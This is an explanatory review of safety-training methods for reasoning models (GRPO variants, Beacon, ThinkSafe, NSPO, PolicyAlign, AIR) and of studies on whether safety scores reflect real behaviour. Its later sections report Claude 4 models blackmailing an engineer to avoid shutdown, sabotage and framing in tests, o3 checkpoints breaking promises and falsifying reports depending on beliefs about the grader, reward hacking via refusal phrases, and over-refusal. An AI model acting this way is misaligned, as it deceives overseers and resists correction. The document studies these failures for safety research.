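Some versions of GRPO add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses so that it keeps exploring. When the advantages are zero, only this bonus and the KL penalty remain. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty and $\gamma$ the weight of the bonus. For one prompt, the policy then maximizes

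$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\gamma\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The solution raises every reference probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

Since $\alpha$ is less than 1, this makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the model has three unsafe answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. With equal weights, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The model still gives only unsafe answers, but it varies them more. Chen and colleagues call this unsafe diversification. In their experiments on difficult prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high while their meanings grew more varied.

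The theorem assumes that every response within reach is unsafe, which rules out the case where the bonus would help. If the model has one unsafe answer at 99% and a refusal at 1%, the same formula raises the refusal to 9%. The chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe answers then rises from 8% to 53%, and such a group gives GRPO a reward difference to learn from. But if the 99% is split among 99 unsafe answers at 1% each, the probabilities are already even and the refusal stays at 1%. Whether exploration finds a safe answer therefore depends on how many unsafe answers share the rest of the probability.

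The experiments also used unusual settings. The original GRPO has no entropy bonus, but Chen and colleagues' basic GRPO objective includes one with a weight of 1. It also gives the KL penalty a weight of 1, which is 25 times the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. Under Vojnovic and Yun's formulas, a KL penalty this strong can leave a harmful answer quite common after training, even without an entropy bonus. If the GRPO baseline used these settings, it was probably weaker than a well-tuned version.

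### What Beacon adds to GRPO

Beacon first filters each group. It ranks the responses by advantage, pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then keeps the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps. In a group of eight, this drops the two middle responses. The reasoning is that responses with advantages near zero dilute the useful signal. That makes sense for graded scores, which Beacon uses. With yes-or-no scores, the dropped responses could matter. In a group with three safe and five unsafe responses, the filter would drop two unsafe ones, each with an advantage of −0.77, removing 40% of the penalty on unsafe answers.

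Filtering can't help when all the advantages are zero. For every harmful prompt, Beacon therefore also trains on a safe reference answer $y^*$ with $T$ tokens, by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\big)$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer and its reasoning. It gives the model an example to learn from even if all its own attempts were unsafe. The reference answers come from the training data of *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method that gets safe answers from the model itself.

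To limit over-refusal, Beacon scores harmful and harmless prompts differently. A public reward model rates each response for safety $s$, usefulness $u$ and honesty $o$, and the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\[1mm] \min\!\big(s,\;\tfrac{s+u+o}{3}\big) & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

A response in the wrong format gets zero. Suppose the model refuses a harmless request and gets 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. Its reward is 0.6, while a useful answer with 0.9 on all three gets 0.9. Under the safety score alone, the refusal would score higher. But on harmful prompts the reward excludes usefulness, so it doesn't favor an informative refusal over a flat one, as OpenAI's product reward does.

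Finally, Beacon adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts only, to keep the model's ordinary behavior close to what it was before safety training. Chen and colleagues argue that this leaves the policy free to change on harmful prompts, but their algorithm also keeps GRPO's usual KL penalty on all prompts, so changes there are still penalized.

### The comparison on Qwen3-8B

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. They report average safety error, the mean of the harmful-response rates on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest. The last column shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests. All figures are percentages.

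| Method | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refusals | Average safety error | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.05 | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 19.57 | 76.08 |
| DPO | 31.89 | 2.88 | 34.90 | 2.00 | 17.92 | 78.93 |
| GDPO | 28.74 | 2.56 | 31.50 | 1.60 | 16.10 | 77.56 |
| GRPO | 27.74 | 2.24 | 30.10 | 2.00 | 15.52 | 78.07 |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 23.24 | 1.89 | 23.24 | 1.60 | 12.49 | 78.70 |
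| ThinkSafe | 9.14 | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 4.50 | 78.42 |
| Beacon | 3.99 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.88 | 80.64 |

Beacon had the lowest safety error, far below GRPO's. GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately, did slightly worse than GRPO, as did two other variants meant to prevent advantage collapse. This supports the view that restoring some difference between advantages isn't enough if the group contains no safe answer.

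But ThinkSafe, which uses no reinforcement learning, closes 11.0 of the 13.6 points between GRPO and Beacon. Supervised training on the kind of safe answers that Beacon borrows can therefore produce most of the improvement. This makes the result for supervised training followed by GRPO hard to understand, because if it used the same answers, adding GRPO nearly tripled ThinkSafe's safety error. The table row for that combination also has identical scores on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, which may be a copying mistake.

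Beacon's reasoning gains over the original model may also overstate its benefit. Even training on short, fixed refusals, which sharply reduced reasoning accuracy in *Safety Tax*, raised average reasoning accuracy here from 76.1% to 78.0%. Much of that increase came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where almost every method scored 7 to 11 points above the original model. The original model's GPQA score may have been too low for reasons unrelated to safety. Beacon's lead of about 2 points over the other trained models is the better estimate of its benefit.

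Llama-Guard-3 judged which responses in the table were harmful. GPT-6 and human annotators gave similar averages for Beacon (2.10% and 1.94%) and put ThinkSafe at 5.31% and 4.89%, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on one classifier.

Chen and colleagues also tried four automated attacks on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average, the attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Beacon, 6.6% against ThinkSafe and 11.8% against GRPO. GRPO's 11.8% is lower than its harmful-response rate on ordinary HarmBench prompts for every model in the main comparison. Attacks should make harmful answers more common, so the two tests probably used different prompts or different standards of harm.

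### Where GRPO made things worse

GRPO's results varied a lot between models. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), GRPO cut the average safety error from 39.1% to 16.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. GRPO's HarmBench score (18.8%) was slightly better than Beacon's (20.9%), but Beacon refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts and did far better on the other two harm tests.

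On Qwen3-4B, GRPO reduced harmful responses on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but raised them from 8.3% to 32.0% on StrongREJECT. Because of that increase, the model's average safety error rose from 22.6% to 24.9% instead of falling to 19.0%. Chen and colleagues don't explain the increase.

The DeepSeek results also show that training on supervised safe answers doesn't always beat GRPO. GRPO had a lower average safety error than ThinkSafe on both the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, although on the 8-billion model this came with many extra refusals. Beacon beat both methods on average, but its 7-billion model still gave harmful responses to 30.9% of HarmBench prompts, close to GRPO's 31.9%.

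### Supervised answers or filtering?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of Beacon one at a time on Qwen3-8B to find out which ones matter. They also tested filtering alone and filtering with supervised answers.

| Version | Reported safety error | XSTest refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Beacon | 1.88% | 1.20% | 80.64% |
| Without filtering | 5.42% | 1.40% | 79.21% |
| Without supervised answers | 4.68% | 1.60% | 79.45% |
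| Without separate rewards | 2.04% | 7.80% | 79.96% |
| Without the extra KL penalty | 2.25% | 6.60% | 79.94% |
| Filtering and supervised answers only | 2.36% | 14.40% | 78.89% |
| Filtering only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 78.26% |

The safety column can't be calculated the same way in every row. In the main comparison, the safety average covers four tests, including the XSTest refusal rate. Filtering and supervised answers has a refusal rate of 14.40%, which would add 3.60 points to a four-test average, so its reported 2.36% can't include all four tests. The 1.88% for complete Beacon is the mean of all four. If the other rows average only the three harm tests, the comparable figure for complete Beacon is 2.10%, and removing the separate rewards barely changes harm.

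Some conclusions still hold. The separate rewards and the extra KL penalty clearly reduce over-refusal. Removing either the filtering or the supervised answers makes harmful responses two to three times as common. This is true under both readings of the column because over-refusal hardly changes in those two rows.

Taken at face value, these results mean that filtering matters slightly more than the supervised answers. This is surprising, because Chen and colleagues added the supervised answers to fix the all-unsafe groups, and filtering can't create a safe answer. The supervised answers also barely changed the share of sampled responses to harmful prompts that were safe, which was 50.4% without them and 50.6% with them. Beacon without filtering did a little worse than ThinkSafe, which needs only the supervised answers.

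Filtering alone had a reported safety error of 5.16%, against 15.52% for plain GRPO. That difference looks too large to attribute entirely to a filter that drops only two of eight responses. The two runs may have differed in something else, such as the reward. Without repeated runs, the ablation is decent evidence that the combination works, but it doesn't reliably show how much each part contributes.

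### ThinkSafe: telling the model to refuse

A model that gives eight unsafe answers to a prompt may still be able to give a safe one. ThinkSafe, which appeared in January 2026, adds an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. A frozen copy of the model writes answers with their reasoning, and Llama-Guard-3 removes the unsafe ones. The model then trains on the remaining answers with the instruction left out, so that it learns to refuse without it. For harmless prompts, the model trains on its own ordinary answers.

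With the instruction, Llama-Guard-3 rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts and 4.84% of the smallest Qwen3 model's. So on these prompts, the models could nearly always write a safe answer when told to. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for a model without earlier safety training.

They also give a mathematical reason for using the model's own answers. Let $\alpha$ now be the chance that the original model's response passes the safety filter, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ be the original model restricted to responses that pass. For any distribution $q$ that contains only passing responses,

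$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}\big)$$

The first term is the least the model must change to become safe, which is 0.69 if half its responses pass and 3.0 if only 5% do. The second term is zero when the training answers are the model's own filtered responses, and positive when they come from another model with a different distribution. The refusal instruction changes the mix of safe answers, so ThinkSafe doesn't reach the exact minimum on harmful prompts.

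The experiments mostly support this account. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on safe answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals in Qwen3-4B's training data, the model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8% instead of 77.2%.

Their test of the refusal instruction is less convincing. They sampled five answers per prompt without the instruction and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. This left Qwen3-8B with a safety error of 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. But a prompt that the model answers safely half the time would pass this filter only 3% of the time, so the filter discarded most of the prompts the model could have learned from. Keeping any safe answer would have been a fairer comparison.

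Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO only on Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. The GRPO reward combined a classifier's safety score with a score for correct formatting. Their comparison also includes on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and is trained, token by token, to match a copy of itself that is given the refusal instruction.

| Method | Average safety error | Reasoning | Hours |
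|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2% | 45.0% | none |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless prompts | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO and took a seventh of the time because it generates the answers only once. The KL penalty recovered most of the small loss in reasoning. The model trained with ThinkSafe was still weak on safety, giving harmful responses to 34% to 40% of the prompts in each harm test. On Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, ThinkSafe lowered the average safety error to between 3.0% and 5.6%.

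Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the training answers and judged the results, which could have made ThinkSafe look better than it was. Lee and colleagues checked this by filtering with WildGuard and still judging with Llama-Guard-3. The average for Qwen3-8B rose from 4.50% to 5.05%, so most of the gain didn't depend on using the same classifier for both.

### Protecting other abilities by projecting the update

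Null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO) addresses the safety tax rather than the lack of safe answers among the samples. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* so that GRPO could change how a model responds to dangerous requests without affecting its mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights $W$. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of mathematics, code and common-sense questions through the original model and collected the input vectors at each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K=0$, then

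$$(W+\Delta)K=WK$$

and the layer gives the same output as before on all those examples. NSPO enforces this by multiplying each gradient by a projection matrix, which removes the part that would affect the collected inputs.

Suppose a layer has two-dimensional inputs, and the general examples all lie along $(1,0)$. A harmful prompt produces the input $(1,1)$, and GRPO's gradient for one row of weights is $(2,3)$. The projection changes this gradient to $(0,3)$. An update along $(0,3)$ doesn't change the layer's output for the general examples, but it still changes the output for the harmful prompt, by 3 times the step size instead of 5.

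In a real model, the general examples use every direction at least slightly. NSPO therefore treats a direction as free when the examples' use of it falls below a cutoff. A stricter cutoff protects abilities better but leaves less room for safety training. Increasing the number of general examples had the same effect. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never works against the safety objective, but if a harmful prompt uses only protected directions, the step has no effect on how the model handles that prompt.

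NSPO also drops GRPO's KL penalty, which pulls the policy back toward a less safe model. In an ablation, GRPO without the penalty became safe but lost general ability, while GRPO with the penalty kept its general ability but was much less safe. NSPO largely avoided both problems. The fairness of this comparison depends on the penalty's weight, which the paper reports as 0.1 in the main text but 0.001 in its list of settings.

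The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first two columns are harmful-response rates and the last two are accuracy in mathematics.

| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

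W-DOOR, the method with separate terms for refusal and harmful text, made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its accuracy on MATH, while NSPO didn't reduce it. NSPO also needed only 40% of the safety data, and using all of it made virtually no difference. Advantage collapse may partly explain why the extra data added so little. The original model already answered 97% of the test prompts from the same dataset safely, so it's likely that many training groups contained only safe answers and provided no training signal. Projection can't fix that, or help when every answer in a group is unsafe, because the gradient is already zero in both cases.

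Protecting mathematics and code also doesn't protect harmless requests that look dangerous. Such requests probably produce inputs close to those that harmful requests produce, and the 1,000 general examples weren't chosen to represent them. The main comparisons by Niu and colleagues don't test for over-refusal, but a later study by another team does.

### PolicyAlign: learning from written rules

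*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy self-distillation to teach a model written safety rules. A strong language model uses the rules to write requests that would break them. The model being trained answers each request without being given the rules. Training then moves its probability for each token toward that of a teacher, a second copy of the model that is given the rules. This method doesn't compare responses with each other, so it provides a training signal even if every answer is unsafe.

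Some invented requests are of little use because the model answers them the same way with or without the rules. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the requests where the rules change its answer most. With the same amount of training, this selection raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B resisted from 74% to 88% on WildJailbreak and from 72% to 84% on Fortress, another test.

They compared their method with NSPO and with GRPO, using a reward model that was given the rules. The harmful-response rate is an average over four tests. The XSTest column shows how often the model fully answered harmless prompts, so higher is better.

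| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Harmful responses | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Original model, shown the rules | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 82.0% |
| NSPO | 8.2% | 84.8% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% |

NSPO preserved mathematics and general knowledge well, but it lowered the share of harmless prompts the model answered by about 10 percentage points. PolicyAlign lowered that share by about half as much and was slightly safer, though the three trained models differed little in harm.

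PolicyAlign's model also became much safer than the original model was when given the rules, which is surprising because the method copies a teacher given the same rules. The likely reason is that the teacher's weights are a moving average of the trained model's, so the teacher becomes more cautious as the model does. Training used only requests that break the rules, which may explain why some of that caution spread to harmless requests.

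## 2026: do better safety scores mean safer behaviour?

Most safety results so far come from chat prompts much like those used in training, and scores on such prompts can mislead. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward rose while the model got worse at programming, and HydroX AI graded its models with the same reward model it had used to train them. Chen and colleagues checked Beacon with other judges, whose results supported its lead over ThinkSafe. But those judges scored the same answers to the same prompts, so their results don't show how the model would behave if the wording or situation changed.

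### Rankings change with the measure

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and DPO with two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. All four started from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model. KTO learns from single responses labelled good or bad. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference comparison and needs no reference model. The comparison did not include GRPO.

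No method was best on every measure. On unfamiliar data, DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers, while DPO and PPO were the safest. PPO best combined short answers with proactivity, which here means offering a useful alternative when refusing. ORPO's safety fell sharply on unfamiliar prompts, so a developer who tested it only on prompts like the training data would have overestimated its safety. The safety score combines harmful answers, needless refusals and a broader harmlessness rating, so a method that gives too many harmful answers could get the same score as one that refuses too often.

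Rankings on some measures also depend more on the choice of judge than others. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each response was better than, worse than or equivalent to a reference answer, and human experts did the same for a sample of 1,920 responses. The judge agreed with the experts 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% on conciseness. A different judge could therefore easily change the conciseness ranking, but seems less likely to change the safety ranking. Janiak and colleagues also report that checks with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini supported their results. However, percentage agreement can be high just because one label is very common, so 98.4% may overstate how well the judge handles difficult cases.

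### The same task in checkable and open-ended forms

A model may refuse a plain harmful request but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to remove this inconsistency with an addition to GRPO. They wrote several prompts for each task. Some, called anchors, are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions that a simple rule can grade. The others are open-ended, and for safety tasks they put the request into common jailbreak templates. A frozen copy of the starting model judges the responses to these safety prompts.

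One way to encourage consistency is to penalize any gap between the average rewards on the two kinds of prompt. But training can also close that gap by making the model worse at the anchors. The new method, anchor invariance regularization (AIR), avoids this by treating the anchors' average as a fixed target. GRPO still compares the responses to each prompt as usual. For each response $y_i$ to an open-ended prompt, the policy also maximizes

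$$\lambda\,\big(\bar{r}_{\text{anchor}}-\bar{r}_{\text{open}}\big)\,r_i\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is an average reward and $\lambda$ is a small fixed weight. Suppose the anchors average 3 and the open-ended responses average 2. The difference is +1, so the term raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward. A safe, friendly answer in the right format has a reward of 3.75 and an unsafe one has 0.25, so the safe answer gets 15 times the push.

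If the open-ended average is instead 3.5, the difference is negative and the term pushes against high-scoring responses, on the assumption that the judge is probably overrating them. It does this even when they deserve their scores. AIR also doesn't help when every sampled answer is unsafe, because each answer gets the same small push and these pushes cancel out over many samples.

The table shows safety results for Qwen-2.5-14B, with GPT-4.1 judging the open-ended responses. A task counts as fully correct only if the model handles every version of it. Different models and procedures produced the new prompts.

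| Method | Familiar prompts correct | Familiar tasks fully correct | New prompts correct | New tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 96.9% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty on any gap | 82.2% | 35.4% | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| GRPO with AIR | 98.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 60.8% |

Plain GRPO looks nearly perfect on familiar prompts but fully handled only about one in seven new tasks. AIR raised this to about three in five. GPT-5.2, without this training, got 85.1% of the new prompts right but fully handled only 26.5% of the tasks.

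The gain in consistency may be less general than it appears. The percentages are consistent with 102 new tasks with four prompts each. If GRPO's mistakes were random, 73.0% accuracy on single prompts would have made about 28% of tasks fully correct, twice the actual figure. Its mistakes must have been spread unusually evenly across tasks, perhaps because it failed on one type of prompt nearly every time. AIR's 60.8% is almost exactly what random mistakes would produce at its accuracy. AIR may therefore have fixed one weak format without making the model treat all versions of a task alike.

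A second experiment gives better evidence that the anchors can make up for a bad judge. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that rewarded any response containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO soon earned almost the maximum reward but scored poorly with a proper judge. With AIR, the model also earned the rule's reward but became safer according to the proper judge. The safety tasks all come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so neither experiment shows whether AIR increases over-refusal.

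### Training on the test or teaching the reasons

A jailbreak rewords a request within a chat. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change, from chats to fictional tests where the model acted on its own with software tools. In these tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail, and that the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters from ordinary text, including science fiction.

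Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
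| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The model behaved well in every example in the first two datasets, but the explanations differed. To get better explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions about values such as openness and respect for rules while it wrote the examples, then removed the instructions before training. ThinkSafe does much the same with its instruction to refuse.

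The advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas while using about 1/28 as much text, even though the model in it only talks to a user and never has to act. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step misbehaviour was 19%.

A separate automated audit covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Training directly on the test therefore removes a warning sign while leaving much of the wider problem in place. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.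 The audit is stronger evidence than the comparison between these two production models, which differ in many other ways.

When Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's ordinary preference training to select the test-like examples, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in such situations. GRPO using the same reward model would have passed its mistakes on to the policy.

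Broader training material also helped. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented articles, reports or stories written like ordinary text. Documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate of another experimental model from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment fine-tuning, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

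Later fine-tuning can undo safety training, so Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. The benefits did last, but the reinforcement learning itself targeted harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether they would last through long training on mathematics or code.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) provide more direct evidence about GRPO in *Beneficial Trait RL*, which repeats an OpenAI experiment with open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. The model improved in subjects left out of training and on separate alignment tests. Results on other models were much weaker,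 possibly because the synthetic training data wasn't good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

### Behaving well for the grader

A model that behaves well in a new situation may be doing what its developers want, or it may be giving the answers it expects the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) to reward. Both lead to the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking and presents a way to measure it.

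Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants doesn't work well, because it may recognize a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used synthetic documents instead. They trained one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Let $R_1$ be the share of programs in the first style when the grader prefers that style, and $R_2$ the share when users prefer it. The grader gap is

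$$R_1-R_2$$

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Users must have the opposite preference to the grader. Otherwise, a model optimising for user approval might treat the grader's preference as evidence of what users like.

The method gave sensible results on models with known habits. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, and its average grader gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Three other models had learned to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. The method correctly identified whom each model favoured in most tests, but on three of four sets of tasks the user-pleasing model still slightly favoured the grader.

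Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some more complex ones. Preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

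Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
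|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint would look more honest if both checkpoints believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but it is more than twice as likely to break its promise when it believes the opposite. It already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

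### What a run without safety training can show

These checkpoints came from a run meant to improve o3's abilities, with no safety training, so the 87% doesn't estimate how often the released o3 breaks promises. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning aimed at ability can make a model's honesty depend more on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that a safety reward makes a model seek reward, or that GRPO does so more than DPO.

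If safety training starts from a model like the late checkpoint, a rising safety score could mean the model has learned which answers the safety grader scores highly. It might then behave differently when it believes nobody is grading safety. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to make alignment training less effective for this reason, but they did not test it. Safety training could also reduce the grader gap, for example by rewarding honesty in many situations where finishing the task would be easier.

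The evidence for an increase comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The increase may depend on the model or on how it was trained. But a null result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

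### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. More varied training may be one reason. A separate post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

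Varied training favours reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a developer splits 1,000 updates evenly across the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but in only two if there are 500. Reward-seeking can earn reward in all 1,000 updates in both cases. Training can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries, but in the toy model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough.

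This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, where Claude improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to some harmlessness training. But variety can also favour doing what developers intend over narrow tricks, because that strategy works in many environments too. If every grader rewarded exactly the intended behaviour, reward-seeking and doing what developers intend would earn the same reward. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders make mistakes, because a reward-seeking model also collects the reward they give by mistake.

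For GRPO, the effect of adding new kinds of harmful prompts could therefore depend on the judge. With an accurate judge, more variety should help the model learn to avoid harm in general. If the judge accepts dangerous answers whenever they are polite, more variety could teach the model that politeness is enough. Højmark and colleagues suggest tracking the grader gap during training, since a sudden rise might reveal that a grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. They have not yet tested it as a warning system.
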